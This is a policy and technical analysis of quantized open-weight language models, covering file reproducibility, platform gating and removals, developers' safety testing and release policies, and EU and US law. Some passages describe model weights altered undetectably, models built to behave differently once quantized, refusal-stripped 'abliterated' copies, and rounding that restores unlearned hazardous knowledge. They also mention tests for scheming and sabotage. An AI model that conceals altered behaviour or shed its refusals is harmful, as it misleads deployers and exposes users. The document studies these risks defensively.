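None of the 198 popular repositories recorded enough to meet this standard. The weights and any importance matrix could be obtained for up to 148 of them, or 111 if the repository itself had to supply the full-precision file. No repository fully recorded the build environment. The GGUF format has no field for it, and although 19 of the written descriptions named the llama.cpp release, none named the compiler or the processor used for quantization.

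The compiler matters because it can affect how intermediate results are rounded. Some processors can multiply and add in one operation that rounds once, while others round after each step. With three digits of precision, 1.36 × 1.10 + 0.008 comes to 1.51 when rounded after each step, but 1.50 when rounded only at the end. When llama.cpp searches for the best scale for a group of weights, such a difference can lead it to choose another scale, which may change every code in the group.

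Liu and Tsai tested how much the missing details matter by rebuilding several of bartowski's files. This is how many of the 335 tables of weights in the Q4_K_M version of Qwen3.5-0.8B matched exactly:

| Information used in the rebuild | x86 processor | Arm processor |
|---|---|---|
| Software release, importance matrix and standard recipe | 260 | 140 |
| The same, with the uploader's precision for each table | 335 | 193 |
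| The same, with combined multiply-and-add switched off | 335 | 335 |

The label Q4_K_M did not fully describe the file. In this model, bartowski had kept some tables at 32 bits and others at 5, 6 or 8 bits, where llama.cpp's standard recipe would have used different precisions. On the x86 machine, the researchers reproduced none of the model's 23 published precisions from the uploader's labels alone, but all 23 after adding the hidden recipe. Across four models, seven of eight files matched on x86 once the researchers supplied the missing details. They never reproduced the eighth, which came from an older release of llama.cpp.

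Switching off the combined operation made files from the two kinds of machine identical and raised perplexity by 0.06 percent in the one model checked, which could be chance. As of September 2026, llama.cpp hadn't adopted the setting by default. The importance matrix is harder to reproduce. When Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched the published values exactly, and using it changed 141 of the 335 tables in the finished file, so uploaders have to publish the matrix itself for others to reproduce their files.

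The zero-out-of-198 result describes only what uploaders disclose. A rebuilder can still sometimes succeed by guessing, as Liu and Tsai did for at least three of the 198 representative files. Patodiya's five rebuilds of Ollama's files also succeeded without a record of the environment, though those files had no importance matrix, which removed one obstacle.

When a rebuilt file doesn't match the uploaded one, the cause could be an innocent difference between computers or a deliberate change. Statistical tests can tell these apart only if the change is large enough. In Liu and Tsai's main experiments, up to about 0.2 percent of a model's weights could be altered at random without the change being distinguishable from normal variation, and none of the tests they tried detected a small targeted change. They therefore recommend exact rebuilding, where uploaders sign a full list of the inputs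 and independent rebuilders publish whether they got the same file.

Someone can also prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but differently once quantized, so users need to know where the source weights came from as well as who quantized them. An exact rebuild would reproduce such a model, and would also reproduce all five of the broken Ollama files that Patodiya rebuilt, so provenance and behaviour need separate checks.

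### Gates, removals and default precision

On Hugging Face, the owner of a repository decides whether users must accept terms or wait for approval before they download its files. This gate applies only to that repository, so a copy in another account is ungated unless its uploader adds a gate too. Ajibode and colleagues found that people had to wait for permission to download Meta's original Llama 2 weights. Patodiya didn't rebuild the broken versions of Llama 3.2 1B because Meta's original weights were gated, but could still test quantized copies from Ollama and Unsloth. A gate therefore does little to control who uses a model once others redistribute it, with or without permission.

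Platforms can also take files down, and three reasons for doing so are easy to confuse:

| Reason | What the platform has to establish | A suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | The file fails at ordinary tasks while the original succeeds | Replace it, or remove that precision |
| Breach of licence | The uploader had no right to publish it, or broke the conditions | Remove it or correct the terms, even if it works well |
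| Safety | The file is malicious, or more harmful than the versions it would leave behind | Warn, restrict or remove it, and look for copies |

Hugging Face's content rules cover illegal and harmful material, but they don't require a quantized model to reach a minimum score for quality or refusal. The site hosts thousands of "abliterated" models, which suggests that the platform doesn't take models down just for having their refusals removed. Platforms' legal duties depend on the country and the licence.

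Outsiders can rarely tell why a file has disappeared. During their study, Ajibode and colleagues lost access to 95 of the 52,227 repositories and could say only that the owners might have deleted or renamed them. A public reason for each removal would help deployers decide whether to stop using copies they already have, because a hidden fault would affect how the model behaves but a licence dispute might not.

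Removing one file can also leave the same weights available elsewhere. Patodiya found that Ollama's broken Phi-3.5 file was identical to two uploads on Hugging Face under unrelated names. A third upload had the same weights but different metadata. A platform that searched for copies by comparing whole-file hashes would find the first two and miss the third.

Software's default precision probably affects more people than removals do. In 2025, Ollama usually supplied a 4-bit file, often Q4_K_M, when a user requested a model without naming a precision. LM Studio, another program for running models locally, advised users to choose 4 bits or more if their machine could handle it. The broken files in Ollama's library are all below 4 bits and have their precision in their names, so a user who accepts a 4-bit default won't receive them. But people whose machines have the least memory have the most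 reason to choose a smaller file.

The evidence about quality supports a 4-bit default as a reasonable compromise, at least for models with 4 billion parameters or more. The evidence on refusal supports it less firmly, because Kadadekar's mostly reassuring results for Q4_K_M came only from small models. A platform's default files deserve testing first, because users who don't know they can choose another version will get the default.

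### How uploaders choose and replace versions

Publishers can treat the same model very differently, as they did with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Ollama published all four of the lowest precisions in Patodiya's table without calibration, and all four failed. Qwen's own GGUF collection includes only two of them, q2_K and q3_K_M, whose labels suggest AWQ calibration. These solved 102 and 125 of the 164 tasks, respectively. Bartowski made all four with an importance matrix, and three worked well enough to be useful. The fourth, q3_K_S, which Qwen left out, performed poorly in every calibrated version.

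Qwen may have tested the missing precisions and rejected them, or may never have made them. Either way, its users had fewer chances to pick a bad file. A long list, such as bartowski's 23 versions of one small model, lets people fit a file more closely to their memory, but they have to choose between names like q3_K_S and q3_K_M, which don't indicate whether the file works. llama.cpp gives uploaders only limited protection. It requires an importance matrix for its very lowest precisions, but its developers deliberately exempted Q2_K and the Q3_K recipes, the levels at which all seven of Ollama's files failed.

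Some uploaders replace files. Ollama had published a new version of one sampled file before Patodiya's follow-up tests. But in October 2026, two months after the original tests, it was still serving the original versions of the five failed files that had been rebuilt, with no warning on their pages.

A replacement can be hard to notice because publishers on Hugging Face can change the weights in a repository without changing its name. Two people who downloaded the same model a month apart may therefore be running different weights. Ajibode and colleagues found that only 6.6 percent of model names included a version number. Changes to weight files made up about 41 percent of the 1.28 million file changes they recorded, though some of those would have been first uploads or routine saves during training, so not all of them were repairs. A deployer that has tested a file should record its fingerprint,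 keep its own copy, and test again before accepting an update.

An uploader can make this easier by numbering and dating each replacement, saying what was wrong with the old file, and leaving a notice where it used to be. If the uploader only deletes the file, people who already have it won't learn that it had a problem.

### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026, NVIDIA confirmed that it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave the platform open, according to The Next Web. NVIDIA already develops and uploads models and promotes its own 4-bit format, NVFP4. It will also own the best-known site for finding quantized versions, including those made for rival hardware.

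Even a platform that is open to uploads can influence what people download, because it decides which files appear first in a search, which formats its tools support and which publishers it marks as trusted. Whether NVIDIA keeps its promise will depend partly on whether versions in formats such as GGUF and MLX remain as easy to publish and find as NVIDIA's own.

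## What developers have released, withheld or made conditional

Uploaders can work only from what the original developer publishes. In the cases below, developers made safety decisions about whole models. When they published several precisions, they chose them to suit users' hardware and checked them for accuracy. Few releases reported safety tests of specific precisions. For example, Thinking Machines described extensive safety tests of Inkling without naming a precision. The Apertus team measured several precisions but reported no safety test.

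### gpt-oss, a 4-bit original

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 with most of their weights in a 4-bit format. It did not release official 16-bit versions, so gpt-oss is close to a quantized-only release.

Hardware probably explains the choice. OpenAI gives a size of 117 billion parameters for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, a fine-tuned version with the same architecture, and designed it to fit on a single 80 GB card. At 16 bits per weight the model would take 234 GB, or three such cards. To fit on one, it has to average less than

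    80 × 8 / 117 ≈ 5.5 bits per weight

and a little less again once the KV cache takes its share.

OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes the main test, in which OpenAI trained the model to carry out malicious tasks to learn how much harm someone could do with the weights after release. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed, and released it. The test was meant to anticipate modified versions of the model, and hundreds with their refusals removed have appeared since.

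Özcan and colleagues accept that this approach may seem sensible, but object that OpenAI judged its own model, under its own framework, against a baseline that keeps changing. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Both companies may also have judged their models safe, but outsiders could not check.

OpenAI released gpt-oss as 4-bit weights. Its overview of the models mentions extensive safety training and testing but doesn't state the precision of the weights it tested. If OpenAI tested the published files, the results apply directly to what people download. If it tested higher-precision weights, the released model differs from the tested one by one round of rounding. The experiments on small models suggest that this rounding would change the model's skill very little, but they don't establish the same for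 its refusals.

OpenAI's licence, Apache 2.0, lets anyone modify and redistribute the models, so uploaders can convert them to other formats. OpenAI doesn't support these conversions, and it directs users who have problems in llama.cpp, Ollama or similar software to the people who maintain that software.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard checks whether a piece of text breaks a policy that the deployer has written. A company that runs a quantized chat model could use it to catch harmful replies that the model should have refused, but it would not stop people who want to misuse the model, because they would leave it out.

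### What a worst-case test covers

Before it published Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026, Thinking Machines ran a similar test on variants it had trained to comply with harmful requests. Such tests partly cover quantized copies too. If a variant that refuses nothing still gives no worrying help with weapons or hacking, the developer has little need to repeat the misuse tests at every precision. A 4-bit copy that has lost half its refusals should give no more dangerous help than the variant did, because it refuses more and is normally no more skilled.

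This reasoning fails if the developer used unlearning, because the 4-bit copy might then retain more knowledge than the worst-case variant. It also depends on the developer having put serious effort into the adversarial training, since otherwise the variant isn't the worst case at any precision.

Nor does a worst-case test say much about accidental harm, where an ordinary user needs the refusals to work. Thinking Machines covered some of this ground through its outside testers, who had early access to Inkling:

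| Tester | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse that breaks the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, including suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Help with weapons and hacking |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

FAR.AI's findings on weapons and hacking probably still apply to a low-precision copy of Inkling. Handshake AI's findings are less likely to apply, because a small loss of caution matters a great deal in a conversation about self-harm. Thinking Machines doesn't report the numerical precision used in any of these tests or mention quantized versions. A deployer that runs a 4-bit Inkling for vulnerable users would have to repeat Handshake AI's tests.

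The standard was also comparative. For safeguards, it required only that they not be meaningfully weaker than those of existing open-weight models, so a model could pass despite handling vulnerable users badly if those models handled them about as badly.

One of the company's internal tests would suit quantized copies well. It pairs harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The harmless prompts would help identify a copy that had started to refuse more prompts of every kind, harmful or not, as Kaya's 4-bit Llama seems to have done. Testing in many languages would also help, since most quantization experiments have used only English.

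### Releasing in stages

Thinking Machines also proposes that developers widen access to a model gradually. It presents this as a general approach to releases, not as an account of what it did with Inkling. Defenders would get the model first, through a hosted service, so they could find and patch weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it, and vetted safety researchers could examine the weights directly. The public would get monitored access before anyone decided whether to publish the weights. The company stresses that the process might end without the weights being published.

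A natural time to test quantized copies would be when researchers get direct access to the weights. They can round the weights, run the same prompts at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and report any fault while the developer can still act on it. This matters most for a model that has been through unlearning. Thinking Machines doesn't propose such a test.

The company acknowledges that its plan leaves the hardest decisions open. It hasn't settled what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, or what should halt the process. It intends to publish a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping. A slow process would also be a problem, because defenders gain little from early access to a model once better ones have overtaken it.

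### Apertus, from 3 bits to 16

In the Apertus project, Panferov and colleagues wanted to offer models for many kinds of hardware without training each one from scratch. They published 24 new files, 18 of them quantized. Eight of the quantized files are for NVIDIA cards, in FP8 and NVFP4, and ten are for Apple devices, at 3, 4 or 6 bits.

The three new models, which have up to 4 billion parameters, come in all five of these formats. The older 8-billion-parameter model comes in FP8, NVFP4 and 4-bit versions, but not in 3-bit or 6-bit versions.

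The researchers found that the 16-bit versions were almost never the best choice for their size. For example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model stores about 2.0 billion numbers, which take 4.0 GB at 16 bits, and scores 0.382 on the project's multilingual tests. The 4-billion-parameter model stores 4.6 billion numbers, which take about 2.6 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, and scores 0.473 at full precision. Even if rounding lowered that score by a tenth, to about 0.43, it would still score higher than the 1.5-billion-parameter model while taking up two-thirds of the space.

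A drop of a tenth is roughly the worst the team measured, though on different tests. The quantized chat models kept 90 to 104 percent of the original models' average score on four tests of knowledge and common sense. For the base models, which haven't been trained for conversation, loss rose by 0.1 to 0.2. On the usual scale, where perplexity is e raised to the loss, that is a rise in perplexity of about 11 to 22 percent.

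These are separate measurements of the quantized versions, which is more than many publishers provide. But the paper reports no refusal rates at any precision. They would be especially useful here because the team's brief recovery training taught each quantized model to copy an 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, even when the quantized model was much smaller. A quantized model might therefore refuse more or less often than its 16-bit version, either because of the rounding or because it learned from a different model. The retraining could well have improved its refusals, but accuracy scores can't show whether it did.

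The researchers also tested 2-bit versions but released none, and they didn't give a reason in the paper. Poor accuracy is the most likely reason, since models of this size tend to perform very badly at 2 bits.

### What other official versions come with

Google's Gemma 3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 follow a similar pattern:

| Official release | Precisions | What the developer reports about the quantized version |
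|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Mostly 4-bit | Safety tests of the model, precision not given in OpenAI's overview |
| Gemma 3 | 16-bit and 4-bit | A 54 percent smaller rise in perplexity after special training |
| Apertus | 3-bit to 16-bit | Loss and accuracy, no safety test |
| Kimi K3 | 4-bit | Tests of the main release, which is itself quantized |

A developer that publishes seven formats of four models has more than twenty versions to test, compared with one for a developer that publishes a single 4-bit model, so a team might understandably settle for accuracy scores. But running safety tests like Kadadekar's on the 18 quantized Apertus files would have cost very little compared with training the models.

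### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of one of the most popular families of open-weight models, published a summary of its policy on serious risks, which stated for the first time when it would not publish a model's weights. By the next day the document had disappeared from the company's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), though users had saved copies, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek still stands by this version.

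The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with existing ones and assigns it a level. This is how the levels work according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, a detailed news report on the 12-page document:

| Level | The model's position in one risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
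|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open-weight model | Ordinary risk assessment |
| L2 | Level with that model or above it, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a test without guardrails and approval by the ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | Level with frontier models or above them | No publication, unless red-line analysis finds a safety margin and DeepSeek records it internally |

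According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek sets the level separately for each area. A model could be L1 for biology and L3 for hacking. Since the company can't release only part of the weights, the strictest level would apply to the whole model.

Red-line analysis compares the risk that remains after safeguards with a limit the company must not cross. DeepSeek takes its five red lines from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (安远AI), a Chinese safety organisation. Each red line defines a danger by where the model runs, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

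DeepSeek's test without guardrails leaves out the filters that it runs around its hosted service, because people who download a model won't have them. This is a sensible minimum, but it is weaker than what OpenAI and Thinking Machines did, because the model still has the refusals it learned in training. Unless DeepSeek also trains those refusals away before testing, it could underestimate what someone misusing the model would get from it.

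### A threshold that moves

DeepSeek's levels depend on what other companies have already released. On ExploitBench, a hacking test, CAISI gave Kimi K3 32 percent and GLM-5.3 61.1 percent. If DeepSeek used only this test, a new model that scored 50 percent would be L2 and need the committee's approval when Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model. After the release of GLM-5.3, the same model would be L1.

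That is a sensible way to judge added risk, but small additions can still accumulate. The policy partly addresses this. 程 reports that for each danger, DeepSeek records the model's cumulative contribution to the risk as well as its marginal one. Recording the cumulative figure does not establish how much it affects a decision.

DeepSeek's ethics committee, which approves releases, has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep to their own rules when safety conflicts with business. DeepSeek did pay Concordia AI to assess one of its models independently, and Concordia published the results in November. But outsiders will find it hard to examine an internal record of a safety margin, except through the summary and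 reasons DeepSeek promises to include in each model card (the public description that accompanies a release).

### Where precision would fit in

The published accounts of DeepSeek's policy describe no rule for precision or for quantized copies. According to 程, the details that each model card must at least include are the model's version, architecture, size, context length, licence, training data and test results, among others, but not the number of bits. DeepSeek also promises to assess major version updates, but an official 4-bit copy might not count as one. The framework Thinking Machines has outlined contains no rule for precision either.

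This omission could raise or lower a model's level. Suppose, with invented thresholds, that the strongest open-weight model scores 35 percent on a set of hacking questions and the frontier is 45 percent. Sadhu and colleagues' Qwen3 model scored 27.0 after unlearning and 40.3 after they rounded it to 4 bits. DeepSeek would call it L1 if it tested the 16-bit version, and L2 if it tested the 4-bit version that many people would run.

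Conversely, a model that scored 46 at 16 bits and 44 at 4 bits would drop from L3 to L2 if the company planned to publish only the 4-bit version, though two points make little practical difference to an attacker. The simplest way to close both gaps is to set the level by the highest score at any precision, even if the company doesn't plan to publish that version.

### Keeping back a model or a skill

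Several Chinese companies had restricted what they released before DeepSeek adopted its policy. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. They don't give Alibaba's reason, which may have been commercial. In December Alibaba released the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, so it varied which model it released rather than the precision of one model's weights.

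Before launching Hy4 in November 2026, Tencent filtered material on writing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing out of the model's training data, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data amid hacking fears*. It kept defensive material, such as how to find and fix software flaws. InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026) adds that Tencent planned to release the weights later, together with a report on safety tests. Tencent's own testers had found no sign of increased risk.

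Unlike unlearning, filtering training data protects every precision at once, including versions made by third parties. It is less certain that filtering removes enough. Moonshot also removed dangerous hacking data from a recent model's training data, yet Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that the model scored within a few points of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, on an important hacking benchmark. This may be because finding and exploiting flaws depends largely on general programming skill, which no developer wants to filter out. Thinking Machines expects filtering to work better in biology, where much of the knowledge consists of specific protocols and results that a model can't easily work out for itself, but calls this an open question.

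### One version withheld for safety

None of these developers released a model at one precision and withheld it at another on safety grounds. We would count a case only if the developer made or tested the missing version, released the model at another precision, and cited possible harm as the reason for the difference. The closest case is Apertus, whose team tested 2-bit models and released the other versions but did not explain why it left the 2-bit ones out.

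The gaps in developers' releases have other explanations, and they differ in how easily somebody else can fill them:

| What is missing | Example | Reason | Can others supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | Alibaba's flagship Qwen | Not reported | No |
| The 16-bit weights | gpt-oss, Kimi K3 | Probably hardware | No, because rounding discards information |
| A 2-bit version | Apertus | Not given, probably poor accuracy | Yes, from the 16-bit weights |
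| 3-bit and 6-bit versions | Apertus 8B | Not given | Yes, from the 16-bit weights |
| Knowledge of hacking | Hy4 | Risk of cyberattacks | Partly, through further training |

Such a case may still exist. If a team tests a 3-bit file, finds that it no longer refuses harmful requests and deletes it, the team has little reason to tell anyone, and outsiders would see no sign that the file had existed.

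There are also good reasons why developers would rarely withhold a quantized version for weak refusals. They would first have to measure refusals at each precision, and the Apertus paper, the most thorough account of official quantized versions covered here, reports no such measurement. And if the 16-bit weights are already public, withholding the quantized version would mainly protect people who might have used it without knowing that its refusals were weak.

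The developer would protect those people better by publishing its test result along with its decision. One line in the model card would be enough to state the precision, the change in harmful compliance and the set of prompts used. Uploaders would then know which version to test before releasing it themselves.

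## What licences and laws require

Developers who publish a quantized version's precision and refusal results do so voluntarily. The common open-weight licences don't require either. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models mention quantization once, and the laws on advanced models in California and New York don't mention it. Developers therefore mostly have to infer how these texts treat a quantized copy, using broader definitions that no court seems to have tested.

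### What travels with a quantized copy

MIT, Apache 2.0, Meta's Llama 3 licences and Google's terms for Gemma 3 all let people quantize a model and publish the result. MIT and Apache 2.0 are permissive licences, which let people do almost anything with a model if they keep certain notices. The Llama 3 and Gemma 3 terms require notices too, and they forbid some uses.

| Licence | What a quantized copy probably is | What the uploader has to include | When the permission ends |
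|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | A copy of the model or of a substantial portion of it | Copyright notice and licence text | No procedure given |
| Apache 2.0 | An "object" form or a derivative work | Licence text, existing notices and a statement that the uploader changed the files | Copyright permission is irrevocable |
| Llama 3 | A modification or derivative work | The agreement, an attribution notice and the words "Built with Llama" | Meta may end it after a breach |
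| Gemma 3 | A "model derivative" | The agreement, a notice, marks on changed files and the use restrictions as binding terms | Google may end it after a breach |

Gemma's terms are the clearest on whether a quantized model is a derivative, because they count any modification of Gemma as one. Apache 2.0 is less clear, because it defines a derivative as an original work of authorship and an object form as the result of a mechanical transformation. A file that llama.cpp makes with one command looks more like an object form. There is a stronger case for calling the file a derivative if the uploader chose the calibration text and the precision of each table of weights. The distinction makes little practical difference, since the duties to pass on notices cover both.

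None of these licences sets a minimum refusal rate, so a developer can't use them to demand a copy's removal just because quantization has weakened its refusals. Under Apache 2.0 or MIT, the developer could object to a missing notice, but the uploader could normally fix that by adding it. The developer could also object to a name that presents the copy as official, because Apache 2.0 grants no general right to use the developer's trademarks.

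Meta and Google have more power over deliberate changes. Llama 3.2's acceptable use policy forbids intentionally removing safety measures, and Gemma's forbids attempts to circumvent safety filters. An "abliterated" copy therefore probably breaches both, whereas an ordinary 4-bit copy that refuses less often probably doesn't. Llama's policy also forbids people to hide their AI system's known dangers from its users. An uploader who has measured a large drop in refusals and doesn't disclose it might breach that rule, if a downloadable file counts as a system.

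After a breach, Gemma's terms require the user to delete Gemma and its derivatives. Llama's terms require the user to delete the "Llama Materials", which probably include a quantized copy because it contains a version of Meta's weights. The law is unsettled on whether copyright protects weights, since a computer calculates them. If copyright doesn't protect them, the developer would have to rely on the licence as a contract, which is harder to enforce against someone who never agreed to it.

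Even a clear licence prohibition does little to stop determined misusers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly forbade it.

### Who counts as the provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose models on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies this rule. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

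The guidelines list quantization among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The Commission defines "model" broadly, so that anything the provider does after the start of the main training run, or that somebody else does on its behalf, is part of the same model. An official 4-bit version is therefore not a new model, even if the developer pays a contractor to make it. The provider must keep the model's documentation up to date across all such versions.

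Providers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act, and the Commission applies that date to the model's whole lifecycle. Llama 3.2 came out in 2024, so the 2027 deadline would presumably also apply to a new official quantized version of it.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a third-party uploader who modifies another company's model counts as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale harm from the most advanced models, such as help with weapons or serious cyberattacks. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

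### How far quantization falls below the threshold

Suppose an uploader calibrates a 27-billion-parameter model on 262,144 tokens, or 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each, a common amount for GPTQ. Running text through a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the calibration takes

    2 × 27 billion × 262,144 ≈ 1.4 × 10^16 operations

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, because the software also has to calculate how to correct the weights. If the developer trained this model on 36 trillion tokens, a figure that the Commission uses for one of its own examples, the training took

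    6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 operations

The threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the uploader doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold under the guidelines is a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 if the original model poses systemic risk.

| What the uploader knows | Threshold | Threshold divided by the calibration |
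|---|---|---|
| Original training took 5.8 × 10^24 operations | 1.9 × 10^24 | about 140 million |
| Original figure unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | about 2.4 million |
| Original figure unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | about 240 million |

Calibration may not count as training, because for most models the Commission counts only computation that contributes directly to updating the weights. Low-precision arithmetic does not change the total, because under the guidelines every operation counts equally, whatever its precision.

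Quantization-aware training also falls far below the threshold. Training the 27-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, the number used in the Apertus recovery phase, would take about 1.6 × 10^19 operations, roughly one two-thousandth of the lowest threshold in the table. An uploader would need to train on more than 200 billion tokens to cross it.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the threshold for becoming a provider is meant to be high, so that most people who adapt models don't reach it. Those who do need to document only their modification.

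However, computation is a poor measure of how much quantization changes a model. The guidelines' reason for the threshold is that modifying a model usually means training it on more data, so a large change takes a lot of computation. Rounding alters nearly every weight but takes very little computation. Kadadekar's GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B lost most of its refusals, and calibrating a model of that size on 262,144 tokens takes only about 5 × 10^14 operations.

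The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle treat an uploader as a provider after a much smaller modification. The strongest case for doing so would be a 4-bit copy that restored hazardous knowledge the developer had removed from an advanced model, since that would arguably change the systemic risk significantly. But the FAQ presents the one-third test almost as a fixed rule, and an uploader who followed it would have good reason to object to being treated as a provider.

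### What providers owe, and what openness excuses

Providers of general-purpose models normally have to document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them. They also need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

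The guidelines deny this exemption to models whose licences require extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences do this for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama probably doesn't qualify. The guidelines do allow proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses and checks on who is downloading, as long as these don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. A developer could therefore restrict access to a risky version for safety reasons without necessarily losing the exemption.

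The exemption also requires the developer to make the model's parameters public, but the guidelines don't specify a precision. A developer that published the 4-bit weights but kept the 16-bit ones private could argue that it had met this condition, since people can use, modify and share the 4-bit weights. A regulator could reply that the developer had withheld the model's original parameters.

For models with systemic risk, the provider must also test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. The law presumes such risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations. The formula gives a rough idea of which models exceed that threshold. For Kimi K3, it uses only the 104 billion parameters active for each token.

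| Model | Training tokens needed to reach 10^25 operations (EU) | Training tokens needed to reach 10^26 (California) |
|---|---|---|
| A 27-billion-parameter model | 62 trillion | 620 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |

Kimi K3 could plausibly exceed the EU's training-compute threshold for systemic risk. A model that fits on a desktop graphics card at 4 bits usually won't, but the Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

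If a model with systemic risk doesn't comply with the rules, the European Commission can require its provider to reduce the danger or recall the model, though a recall wouldn't reach copies that people had already downloaded. Since August 2026 the Commission can also fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### How the Code of Practice treats versions

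Providers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. Several of the chapter's rules cover different versions of a model, though it never mentions quantization or numerical precision.

Its glossary gives examples of versions, such as those fine-tuned for different purposes or with different safeguards. When a provider assesses systemic risk, it must consider all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with the fewest safeguards and those in wide use. A popular official 4-bit version probably counts as widely used. In a report to the EU's AI Office, the provider must describe the versions it offers, explain how their risks differ and compare their test scores. This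 seems to mean that a provider publishing 16-bit and 4-bit versions should test both.

The Code doesn't expressly require providers to state the precision used in an evaluation. But it requires results that other researchers can reproduce under the same conditions, and it lists disclosing "environmental parameters" as one way to show that a test is sound. Rounding can change the results, so a careful provider would state the precision, though this is an inference.

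A provider can also save work by showing that a version is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The comparison is between single versions, so a 4-bit copy could qualify by comparison with its 16-bit original. It has to meet three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way for the version to cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant quick benchmarks are no higher than the original's, apart from a negligible margin.
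- The provider knows of no difference, in safeguards or anything else, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

Most 4-bit versions would pass the second condition, because rounding the weights usually makes a model slightly less capable. A version would fail if it regained unlearned knowledge, as Sadhu and colleagues' Qwen3-8B did. That model is too small to fall under the Code, but the same result in a much larger model would rule out the shortcut.

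The third condition is easier to abuse, because a provider that has never tested its 4-bit version's refusals doesn't know of any difference. Ignorance would be a weak defence, since the Code tells providers to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and published results showing that quantization can weaken refusals make such a difference easier to foresee. But most of those results come from small models, so a provider could argue that they don't apply to its own.

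The rule on updates has a similar weakness. A provider that deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its earlier safety case must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the change. If quantizing a model makes it refuse less, that could meet this description, but the provider has to test for the loss to know about it. The Code also calls for lighter tests throughout the model's life, and providers could sensibly use these to check each new precision.

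The Code gives less guidance on copies made by outsiders. The European Commission shifts duties to people who make very large modifications partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how these will change the risk. By the same reasoning, the original provider should consider changes it can foresee, and outsiders will almost certainly make 4-bit copies of any popular release. Samwald and colleagues also suggest that providers monitor software repositories to see how people use their models. Together, these points support testing a likely 4-bit copy before publishing the full-precision weights, though neither text states such a duty.

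A provider has to protect its weights from theft until it publishes them, unless somebody has already published a more capable model. A developer that released only a 4-bit version would probably still have to protect the 16-bit weights, because the 4-bit version would normally be slightly less capable.

### California's abandoned definition of derivatives

California nearly passed a law that clearly covered quantized copies. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It also covered their "derivatives", which it divided into four kinds:

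- an unmodified copy
- a copy with changes after training other than fine-tuning
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations
- a copy combined with other software.

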